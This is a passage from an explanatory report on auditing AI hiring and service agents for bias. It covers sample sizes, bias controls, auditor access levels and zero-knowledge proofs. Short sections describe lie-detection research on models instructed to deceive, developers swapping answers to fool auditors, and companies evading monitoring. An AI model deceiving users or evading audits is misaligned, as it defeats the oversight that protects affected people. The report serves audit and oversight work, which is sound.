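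Running the agent repeatedly on the same CV doesn't solve the problem. If an auditor runs 20 CVs 20 times each, there are 400 results but only 20 applicants, and the results for any one CV resemble each other. When the correlation between runs of the same CV is *r*, the results are worth about as much as

number of runs / [1 + (runs per CV − 1) × *r*]

independent applicants. With a correlation of 0.5, the 400 runs are worth about 38. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how much the agent's decision on one person varies by chance, which is a fairness concern of its own.

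Testing with counterfactual pairs takes fewer CVs than comparing real groups of applicants, because the auditor doesn't have to average out differences between applicants. It can't replace that comparison, because an agent may disadvantage a group through differences, such as career gaps, that the pairs hold constant.

### Agents that don't select anyone

An agent that answers customers or negotiates prices has no selection rate, so the auditor must first define a good outcome. For a customer-service agent, it might be a correct answer, a refund, a short wait or a transfer to a human when the customer needs one. For a negotiating agent, it is mainly the price. The auditor can then compare averages between groups, but should also check the extremes, because an agent may give most people the same discount while offering a few members of one group nothing.

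Suppose a sales agent gives one group an average discount of 8% and another 6%, and individual discounts have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the auditor needs about 390 conversations per group, each with a different customer. That is practical for a shop with thousands of customers a week, but not for an agent that negotiates a few large contracts a year.

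Real customers also behave differently, and a harder bargainer will get a better price even from an impartial agent. The auditor can write a script for an invented customer and run it under different names to separate the agent's conduct from the customer's. But a fixed script soon stops making sense if the agent replies differently to each name. A second language model can play the customer and respond to the agent's replies, though it may bargain differently as "Daniel" than as "Danielle". The auditor can reduce this risk by withholding the name from that model and inserting it only into the messages the agent receives.

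Human graders can score the replies for qualities such as politeness or helpfulness after the auditor removes names and other clues to the customer's group. With so many possible measures, some will differ between groups by chance, so the auditor should choose the main ones before seeing any results.

### When nobody recorded the group

All these comparisons require knowing which group each person belongs to, and companies often lack that information. In the pymetrics records, sex is missing for 52% of applicants and race for 60%, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked for them. Sales and customer-service agents usually have even less of this information.

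The simplest remedy is to ask people which group they belong to, explain the reason for asking, and keep the answers where the agent can't read them. Some will decline, and if they fare differently from those who answer, the ratio will be wrong. The auditor can't tell from the answers alone how wrong it is. New York's rules at least require the auditor to publish the number of people whose group is unknown.

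An auditor can also infer group membership, for example by estimating sex from first names, or race from surnames, addresses and census figures. Mistakes usually make a gap between groups look smaller. If an agent selects 50% of one group and 40% of another of equal size, and the auditor labels 80% of each group correctly, the measured selection rates are 48% and 42%, because each labelled group includes some members of the other. The measured ratio is then 0.88 instead of 0.80.

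An auditor can correct for errors in inferred groups if they know the error rate from a sample of people who stated their group. The correction fails when the errors are related to outcomes. A Black applicant whose name and address suggest a White one may escape a bias that affects others, and the auditor will count that applicant's success in the wrong group. Inferred groups may still be a reasonable choice for studying how an agent reacts to names, since the agent can react only to what a name suggests.

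DCWP forbids inferred data in audits under Local Law 144. An employer with too few records may use other employers' data or test data, and DCWP has set no requirements for how an auditor makes test data. An auditor who invents CVs knows every applicant's group, having assigned it. But the resulting ratio depends on the qualifications, career gaps and addresses the auditor gave each group, so it applies to the employer's real applicants only if they resemble the invented ones.

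## How an auditor checks that bias controls work

If tests show that the hiring agent shortlists too few women, the vendor may answer that it has a bias control for that. An auditor can then make three separate findings, though audit reports can easily merge them. The control exists if someone has built it or adopted it as policy, which a document is enough to show. It operates if it acts on real decisions as its designers intended, which logs may show. It works if it reduces unfair differences without causing others, which usually takes an experiment to show.

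An auditor can test a bias control by running the agent on the same applications with the control on and off. This gives stronger evidence than comparing results from before and after the control was introduced. Suppose the impact ratio for women rose from 0.72 in spring to 0.85 in autumn, and the vendor added a control in between. The ratio may have risen because different people applied in autumn or because the developer updated the model. Running the same applications both ways rules out both explanations. The auditor should use copies of old applications so that switching off the control doesn't affect anyone's chance of getting a job.

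### Where controls act

Bias controls can act at six points, and each needs its own evidence.

| Where it acts | Example | Evidence that it operates | Comparison with it switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Correcting or reweighting old hiring decisions | Training records that tie the corrected data to the model in use | Train a second version on the uncorrected data |
| Training | Penalising the model for scoring equal candidates unequally | Training code, settings and logs | Train a second version without the penalty |
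| Model internals | Neutralising the model's representation of race | The code that runs in the live service | Run the same model without the edit |
| Instructions | Telling the agent to ignore race | Traces of what the model received at each step | Delete the instruction and run the agent again |
| Outputs | Adjusting the final ranking | Rankings from before and after the adjustment | Compare the two rankings |
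| Human review | Having a recruiter approve the shortlist | Time spent, changes made and what the recruiter saw | Have recruiters choose without seeing the agent's ranking |

A vendor can delete an instruction in minutes, and an employer can arrange the test of its own recruiters. Controls in the data or training are harder to test if they belong to the model's developer, because only the developer could train a second version for comparison. In each comparison, the auditor should look at results for the groups the control was meant to help and for other groups, and at how well the agent does its job.

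### When the system predicts the wrong thing

Leaving race out of a system is one of the simplest bias controls, but it can operate perfectly and still fail to prevent bias. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a US health-care example that predates AI agents. The paper examines software that scored patients so that hospitals could offer extra care to those with the most complex needs. The software did not use race, but it used predicted cost as a stand-in for need, and hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

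The program also had doctors review information about patients with lower but still raised scores and decide whether to enrol them. Of the patients enrolled in the program, 19.2% were Black. Drawing patients at random from those with the same scores would have made the share 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have made it 26.9%, so the doctors could have done better.

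Changing what the software predicted made more difference, though people often misquote the size of the effect. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. In the simulation that produced those figures, Obermeyer and colleagues instead swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a program choosing them in advance can only predict.

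To test the change, the researchers trained two models in the same way on the same records, one to predict costs and the other to predict chronic illness. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring 3% with the first model and 26.7% with the second. The patients chosen for illness accounted for a smaller share of all costs than those chosen for cost (12.1% compared with 16.5%), so a hospital that mainly wanted to save money might object to the change.

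The software's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than White patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the new target would work, but it comes from past records. The manufacturer and researchers planned to include the change in a later version, and the study doesn't report any results from its use.

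The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. They got the software's inputs, scores and target, and records of the patients' later health, through a hospital that used it. They needed the health records because Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so an auditor with only scores and costs would have found the software fair. An auditor might not need many health records, though. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a tool called AEquity could identify the least biased of three possible targets from 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available.

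### When an improvement disappears in use

Amsterdam tested its bias control before using it, but the control still failed. The city wanted a model to select welfare applications that deserved investigation. It hired consultants, sought advice from academics and chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, but not sex or ethnic background.

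The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. It first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had staff reinvestigate the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with Western ones.

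To correct this, the city changed how much each example from past investigations counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom caseworkers had judged worth investigating, and more to those they had not. It did the reverse for Western applicants. On the earlier applications, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, which an auditor who looked only at nationality would have missed.

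From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all new applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than non-citizens, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The city dropped the project.

There were too many investigations, probably because the city set the model's threshold too low. More than half of the training examples were cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The reason the bias reversed is less clear, because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening and the city could no longer compare the two on the same applicants. If the city had kept a random tenth of applications under the old procedure, an auditor could have separated the model's effect from a change in who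 applied.

Lighthouse had more access than most outsiders. The city gave it the code, models and documentation, but data protection law prevented the release of individual applicants' records. Lighthouse therefore wrote tests for city officials to run on the real data, and the officials sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, though it couldn't check them against the records. The city also failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly, and an auditor should treat that failure as a finding.

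### When a control meets its target and helps few people

The bias control on housing adverts at Meta, the owner of Facebook, kept working in use, at least by the measure its outside reviewer had to apply. The US government had alleged that Meta's system for choosing who sees such adverts discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build the control, called the "Variance Reduction System", according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*.

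The system compares two sets of shares. One is each group's share of an advert's views. The other is its share of all advert views, over the previous 30 days, by people who fit the advertiser's criteria. The "variance" is

½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of this advert's views − share of eligible people's views|.

If women account for 600 of an advert's 1,000 views (60%) but 50% of eligible people's views, the shares for women and men each differ by 0.1, and the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together. The settlement sets targets for how many adverts must end up with a variance of no more than 10% or 5%.

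Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checks the results every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024.

| Share of housing adverts within the limit | Target, adverts with at least 300 views | Result | Target, adverts with over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
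| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, as it had in Guidehouse's previous report. These are the latest results on the Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025. They may not be the final results, because the department announced in 2023 that court oversight would continue until June 2026.

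The exact match between Guidehouse's figures and Meta's offers only limited reassurance, because Guidehouse calculated its figures from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on invented data. Meta estimates each user's race from surname and postcode, and counts the user in a group only if the estimated probability is high enough. Guidehouse found that the test results depended on this cut-off, and accepted Meta's choice of 50% as standard practice. Its report compares the system's results with the targets but not with what would have happened without the system. It therefore shows that the control operated and met its targets, but not how much difference the control made.

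Imana, Shen and colleagues, who were outside the settlement, supplied that comparison in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They bought adverts as ordinary customers and ran each one with and without the system. The system reduced variance but made reaching each person more expensive, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers also tried an alternative that splits an advert's budget. It reached more people in every group and cost less than Meta's system, so the extra expense resulted from Meta's design.

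The settlement's measure allows this outcome because it counts views, not people. In the example above, Meta could reduce the variance to zero by showing the advert to the same men again until they too account for 600 views. It could also cut women's views to 400, which would make the shares equal without helping anyone. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down". Guidehouse could not have detected the rise in costs, since it received no information about them and ran no adverts of its own.

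### When an instruction works only in the test

Builders of agents are likely to try anti-bias instructions first, because they take almost no effort to add. Earlier studies found that telling a language model to disregard race and sex nearly eliminated bias in simple hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this and then made the tests more realistic. They gave models real CVs under names that suggested different races or sexes, and tested each of four such instructions. Some prompts also included a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

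Adding these details produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, even with the instructions still in place. Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and White candidates rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The effects were also hard to predict. Three leading commercial models of the time showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's company description and asked for a plain yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10% of candidates.

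Removing names didn't solve the problem either. Models favoured anonymous CVs that the researchers had linked to a historically Black university, such as Howard, over those linked to a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The universities may differ in other ways that affect a model's choices, but neutralising race inside the model greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that race was a large part of the cause.

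That edit works on activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it reads. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, and took the difference as a direction that represents race. While the model runs, the edit changes each activation *v* to

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*,

where *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, *v*·*u* measures how far *v* lies along it, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other −1, the midpoint is 1, and the edit sets every activation to 1 along that direction while leaving the rest of it alone. A second direction does the same for sex.

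The edit kept gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1, even though the researchers had found the directions in a separate set of invented texts. The four edited models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points on a general knowledge test. Within the range tested, this is good evidence that editing a model's internals is more reliable than instructing it. The tests covered two races, two sexes and IT CVs, mostly without detailed job descriptions, and no employer used the edited models. Age and disability would need separate tests.

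An outsider can repeat the test of instructions on any model that accepts prompts. The edit requires access to the model's weights, so Karvonen and Marks applied it only to open-weight models. A vendor that rents a closed model could use the edit only if the developer offered it.

### Whether an auditor should judge the goal

A bias control may work even in a system that should not have been built. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit which starts after an organisation has chosen its goal can make an unfair policy look legitimate. They write that the health-care software was "competently predicting the wrong thing." A welfare model could produce false accusations at the same rate for every group and still be part of a punitive system. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains from it, who is harmed by its errors, and whether the people affected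 can contest a decision. They would add these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews rather than create a new regulator.

The usual reply is that auditors need fixed criteria and have no mandate to set policy. If an auditor could fail a system for having a bad goal, the result would depend on the auditor's politics, and a company could look for an auditor who shared its own. Voters can't remove an auditor as they can a city council that investigates too many welfare applicants. Guidehouse had fixed criteria because the Justice Department and Meta had agreed on the targets in advance, so anyone with the same data could check its verdict. But it also had to approve a system that met those targets in a way that reached fewer people.

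Much of this disagreement goes away once the auditor separates the goal from the measure used for it. The health-care software's stated purpose was to find patients with complex needs. An auditor can use health records to check whether cost is a good measure of need, without taking a view on health policy. Whether a hospital should prefer the sickest patients to those whose care it could make cheaper is a policy question. In Amsterdam, a council of welfare recipients sharply criticised the whole project. An auditor could report that objection, and whether the city answered it, without judging whether the council was right.

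An auditor should test the measure against the stated goal and describe who chose the goal and what alternatives they considered, but should not endorse the goal in the verdict. For the hiring agent, the stated goal might be to find people who would do the job well. If the vendor trained the agent to predict whom recruiters had shortlisted in the past, the auditor should test whether those people did do the job well. The auditor can refuse the engagement if the agreed criteria are too narrow to support the claim the auditee wants to make.

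### Three controls on the hiring agent

Suppose the vendor tells the agent to ignore race, adds a filter that checks the final ranking, and requires a recruiter to approve each shortlist. An auditor who checks only documents would find the instruction in the prompt, the filter in the code, and a recruiter's approval in every record.

The instruction may not reach every part of the agent. If separate sub-agents search, screen and rank, the one that searches may have a prompt of its own without the instruction, which the traces would show. Where the model does receive the instruction, the auditor can run a counterfactual test with names that suggest different races, once with the instruction and once without. The auditor should use the employer's own job descriptions and company details as well as the vendor's test prompt. Invented results might look like this:

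| Gap in shortlisting rates between the two sets of names | Vendor's test prompt | Employer's real prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 6 points | 9 points |
| With the instruction | 0 points | 8 points |

The vendor could truthfully report that the instruction eliminates the gap in its own test, even though it reduces the gap among this employer's applicants only from nine points to eight.

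The filter might be set to act when the impact ratio falls below 0.80. If the agent shortlists 20 of 100 White applicants and 12 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.60. The filter can raise it to 0.80 by adding four Black applicants or by removing five White ones. The logged ratio would be the same either way, but in the second case no Black applicant gains anything. The auditor therefore needs the names on the list before and after the filter. The filter can act only on applicants whose race the employer has recorded. Choosing people by race to correct a ratio may be unlawful, so a lawyer should review the rule the filter follows.

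A recruiter who reviews the agent's shortlists may approve them all. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, warns that people who use AI to detect fraud tend to rely too much on its risk scores, and that audits should examine how people use the tool as well as whether it is accurate. If a recruiter spends ten seconds on each shortlist and changes only 2% of them, the approvals are real but are weak evidence that the review catches bias. Even a careful recruiter can't reinstate rejected applicants if they see only the shortlist. To test the review, the auditor can have recruiters choose from some sets of applications without seeing the agent's ranking. If they pick the agent's top-ranked applicants 60% of the time without the ranking and 95% of the time with it, the ranking is strongly influencing their choices.

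Human review can also add bias. If the agent's shortlists are balanced and the recruiter then removes 20% of the Black candidates and 5% of the White ones, the impact ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.84. An auditor who tests only the agent would miss this.

Controls can hide each other's effects too. Suppose the instruction and the filter can each close a gap alone. If the auditor switches off only one, the other still closes the gap, so both look useless. A vendor that removed both on that evidence would bring the gap back. Three controls have eight combinations of on and off. The auditor can easily run the four combinations of instruction and filter on old applications, then give recruiters a sample of the resulting shortlists to review.

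## How much access an auditor needs

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim they are testing. Counting the women on a shortlist takes less access than explaining why a particular woman was left off it. Auditors usually want more access than companies want to give, and they can switch off a hiring agent's filter or rerun the agent on old applications only if the company that runs it agrees.

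### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) divides access into four kinds. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its weights and activations, and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how people built and use the system, and a company can grant it alongside any of the others.

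An agent has more parts than a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report from the defence think tank RUSI, therefore list instructions, tools and filters as separate things that a company can open or close to outsiders. For the hiring agent, the main kinds of access are these:

| Access to | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can do with it |
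|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Shortlists and messages for applications the auditor submits | Run counterfactual tests and calculate selection rates |
| Probabilities | How close the model came to the opposite answer | Detect shifts too small to change a decision |
| Internals | Weights and activations | Suppress the model's representation of sex and compare decisions |
| Training data | Old applications, ratings and web text | Check labels and search for the source of a fault |
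| Documents | Instructions, code and the company's own test results | Find bad rules and aim tests at known weaknesses |
| Logs | Traces of past runs and what happened to real applicants | Calculate impact ratios at each stage |
| Staff | Answers from the people who built and use the agent | Learn about decisions that nobody wrote down |

The labels for levels of access are not standard. Casper and colleagues class training data as outside-the-box access, while Hurel and colleagues include it in white-box access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promises outside evaluators of the riskiest models "sufficient access", but Hurel and colleagues note that nobody has settled what this means. An audit contract should therefore list what the auditor can access rather than rely on a label.

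Auditors also need data and computing power to use their access. An auditor who can query the agent freely but has only 20 CVs can't measure an impact ratio, and one who receives the weights of a large model can't run it without the hardware. One kind of access also doesn't guarantee another. For example, METR's investigators had the transcripts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face but couldn't query the main model.

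### Whether outputs are enough

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, and few people argue for less. Casper and colleagues give five reasons why black-box access isn't enough. In a reply, *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), the blogger mathbabe, whose company audits algorithms, rejects all five as objections to black-box audits.

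An auditor can try only a tiny share of the inputs a system might receive, and has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues conclude that black-box tests miss rare failures, such as harmful behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers. According to mathbabe, working auditors instead take all the historical records they can get and count how the system treated real people. This works well for common faults in past decisions, but it doesn't help with an agent that nobody has used yet, or with a fault that no past applicant triggered. A company also has to hand over those records, which goes beyond black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, so the two sources disagree less than their titles suggest.

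Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box auditor can't study a system's parts separately. If the hiring agent's shortlists are balanced, the auditor can't tell whether the model ranks fairly or a filter corrects its rankings. Mathbabe doesn't see this as a flaw, arguing that an auditor should find out whether something is going wrong and leave the company to find out where. That division of labour suits an agent less well than a system that stays the same, because an employer may later switch off the filter and expose the model's existing bias.

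Black-box results can also mislead. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a company that knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases alone. The auditor mathbabe doesn't care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a battery of discrimination tests. But a pass on last year's applicants is evidence about this year's only if the jobs, the applicants and the agent are similar. Using real records does make it harder for a company to prepare, because it has already made the decisions being tested.

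The remaining two reasons are that explanations based on inputs and outputs often get the causes wrong, and that finding a failure doesn't show how to repair it. mathbabe accepts both points but thinks they don't matter, arguing that explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense and that an auditor paid to make repairs would have an incentive to find problems, especially fixable ones. An auditor can work without explanations or repairs if the audit's criterion is a selection rate. An auditor asked whether age influenced a decision has to look for a cause, but can often find it with a counterfactual test, which doesn't require access to the system's internals.

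Internal access is most useful for showing that a model lacks some tendency. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can search for examples and fail to find any. An auditor with internal access can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier can't do it, the model probably lacks the information it would need to flatter users this way. An auditor could try the same with applicants' ages in a hiring model, but the classifier would probably succeed, because the dates on a CV reveal age. That would show only that the model could use age, not that it does.

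### What companies have to lose

Companies object, with reason, that auditors could leak trade secrets, personal data or the model itself. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including the weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. They also warn that attackers could steal an auditor's login details, and that an auditor's access could stay open after the work ends.

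Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used only queries to extract training data from models or train copies of them. Privacy is a particular concern in hiring, because the vendor's traces and examples contain real people's CVs.

Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality contracts, professional rules and legal penalties. They add that a developer's own employees may be the greater danger, since rivals regularly recruit them. The objection is also much stronger for some kinds of access than others. Stolen weights would let a rival run the model, but the hiring agent's instructions and log totals are worth far less to a thief, and an auditor can use them to answer many of the questions in a bias audit.

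### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps an auditor compared with more data or computing power. They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to produce the audit's verdict from whatever the auditor could see. They varied the probe's access, starting with the model's output and adding the model's internal layers one at a time. They also varied the amount of data (the number of queries or transcripts) and the computing power, measured by the number of parameters in the probe.

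For each of three tasks, the researchers ran every combination 64 times and drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another, such as using more queries when access is limited.

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data with five features. They rewarded a gap in some classifiers and penalised it in others, so the true gaps varied widely. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, except with the smaller probes. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, but access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is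 the difference between two average outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs already has the information needed to estimate it.

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. A hiring vendor could do this by returning the result for a similar but younger applicant. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and made each swap hard to spot by choosing a nearby input that the classifier put in the opposite class with similar confidence.

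Probes given only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters they had. Access to the classifier's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and its last hidden layer added another 0.06. (Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between input and output.) The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer, closest to the input, added 0.05. With all of this access, the average AUC was still only about 0.69.

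The output-only probes failed partly because of the design. A single "yes" could be the answer to almost any input, unless the auditor knows the model well enough to predict its answers. A real auditor might catch a swap in other ways, such as by submitting the same application through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the answers.

For the lie-detection task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They took transcripts from an existing dataset in which a user asks whether a statement is true and the model has hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

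Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Extra data only partly made up for missing access.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The value of access also varied by model. Full access added 0.21 for the Mistral model but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone.

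The same probes did worse on three new kinds of lie, including false denials of knowledge to a user who had stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which the model chose a different answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, it fell to about 0.5 for Llama and Mistral. More data often made these results worse, and so did more access for some kinds of lie, probably because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. An auditor buying a lie detector with an excellent test score should therefore ask which kinds of lie it was trained on.

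The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers and synthetic data, and none of the three tasks involved an agent. The researchers also trained the probes for those two tasks on more than a thousand classifiers whose true answers they knew, and no auditor has that many hiring agents with known biases. The finding that outputs matter most for measuring a fairness gap should still apply to agents, because the gap is defined by outputs. The number of queries needed will probably differ, since an agent's results vary from run to run and depend on its searches.

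### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* links the confidence readers can place in an audit to the auditor's access. It proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for safety and security audits of companies that build the most capable models. These range from a level where the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust to one where the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive them.

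| Level | Typical length and access | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a system, some documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months; some internals, samples of logs and training data, interviews across departments | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
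| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data, power to examine any decision | The company has had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

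The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It estimates that level 1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels cost several million dollars a year, but it calls these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 it described level 1 as achievable and projected that level 2 would be ready by mid-2026, given some investment. It said levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

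The principle applies to any audit, although these levels don't measure fairness and their costs are a poor guide to the price of a bias audit of one agent. The hiring agent's auditor should report whether they drew the sample of traces themselves or accepted the vendor's selection, because the same impact ratio is much weaker evidence if the vendor chose the traces.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, takes a more cautious position. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and weights. The Forum accepts that access should vary with the purpose. Confirming a company's test results may require access to the model and details of the original method, while independent testing usually needs more hands-on use. The Forum adds that assessors may benefit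 from a version of the model with limited safety training. The document doesn't cover broader AI auditing, so it doesn't directly reject the four levels.

The Forum and *Frontier AI Auditing* both call for access to match the purpose of the work. Level 1 would fit within the Forum's approach, but levels 3 and 4 would not fit easily because they open up training data and weights. The two also differ over who decides on access. The Forum describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for independent mediation when the developer and auditor disagree. "Minimum necessary" is a reasonable limit once the parties have agreed on the claim to test, but if the company alone sets the minimum, it can rule out a test that might embarrass it.

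### Checking without disclosure

Auditors can sometimes check secret material without taking it away. The simplest way is to work in a secure room at the company, as nuclear inspectors do at the sites they visit. *Frontier AI Auditing* also points to mergers, where "clean teams" read a rival's confidential records but take no part in decisions that could exploit them.

Access can also come in stages. In one scheme that Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, writes tests there, and then submits them to run on the real ones. Lighthouse Reports worked similarly in Amsterdam, where officials ran its tests and returned totals. The auditor then has to trust whoever runs the tests. A secure enclave, which is hardware that hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner, could reduce the need for that trust. The non-profit OpenMined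 has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further, by letting a company prove that it did a calculation correctly on data it keeps secret. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, designed an audit that works in four steps:

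1. The company publishes commitments to its training data and weights, such as hashes, which fix the files without revealing them.
2. It publishes a proof that training on that data produced those weights.
3. The auditor sends a question in the form of a program, such as one that counts the women whom recruiters rated suitable.
4. The company runs the program and publishes the answer, with a proof that it used the committed files.

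Anyone can check a proof in about 10 milliseconds without learning anything else about the data or weights, though the method does reveal the model's architecture. The cost was as low as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The proofs guarantee that the calculation is correct, but not the quality of the data. If the vendor had recorded applicants' sex wrongly, the company could still prove that it had correctly counted the wrong labels.

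Proving how a company trained a large language model is still impractical. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work on such proofs as only beginning to produce prototypes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead proves how the finished model performs. The auditor chooses a measure and a pass mark, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the test texts only after this, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The measure can be a gap between groups, such as the difference in how readily the model predicts "shortlist" for CVs with men's and women's names.

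Generating the proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking them took under half a second. The researchers measured only the models' main operations, as components, on texts of 512 tokens. The method uses weights rounded to whole numbers, so an auditor would need to know that the deployed model behaves the same way as the rounded one.

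Costs are falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token for a model with 32 billion parameters. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 30.2 picoseconds on a smaller model, though on slower hardware. *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights, but it cites another system, FlashProve, that does so at 0.56 picoseconds per parameter in use. At that rate, the time to prove one run of an agent would be

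parameters in use × tokens processed × 0.56 picoseconds.

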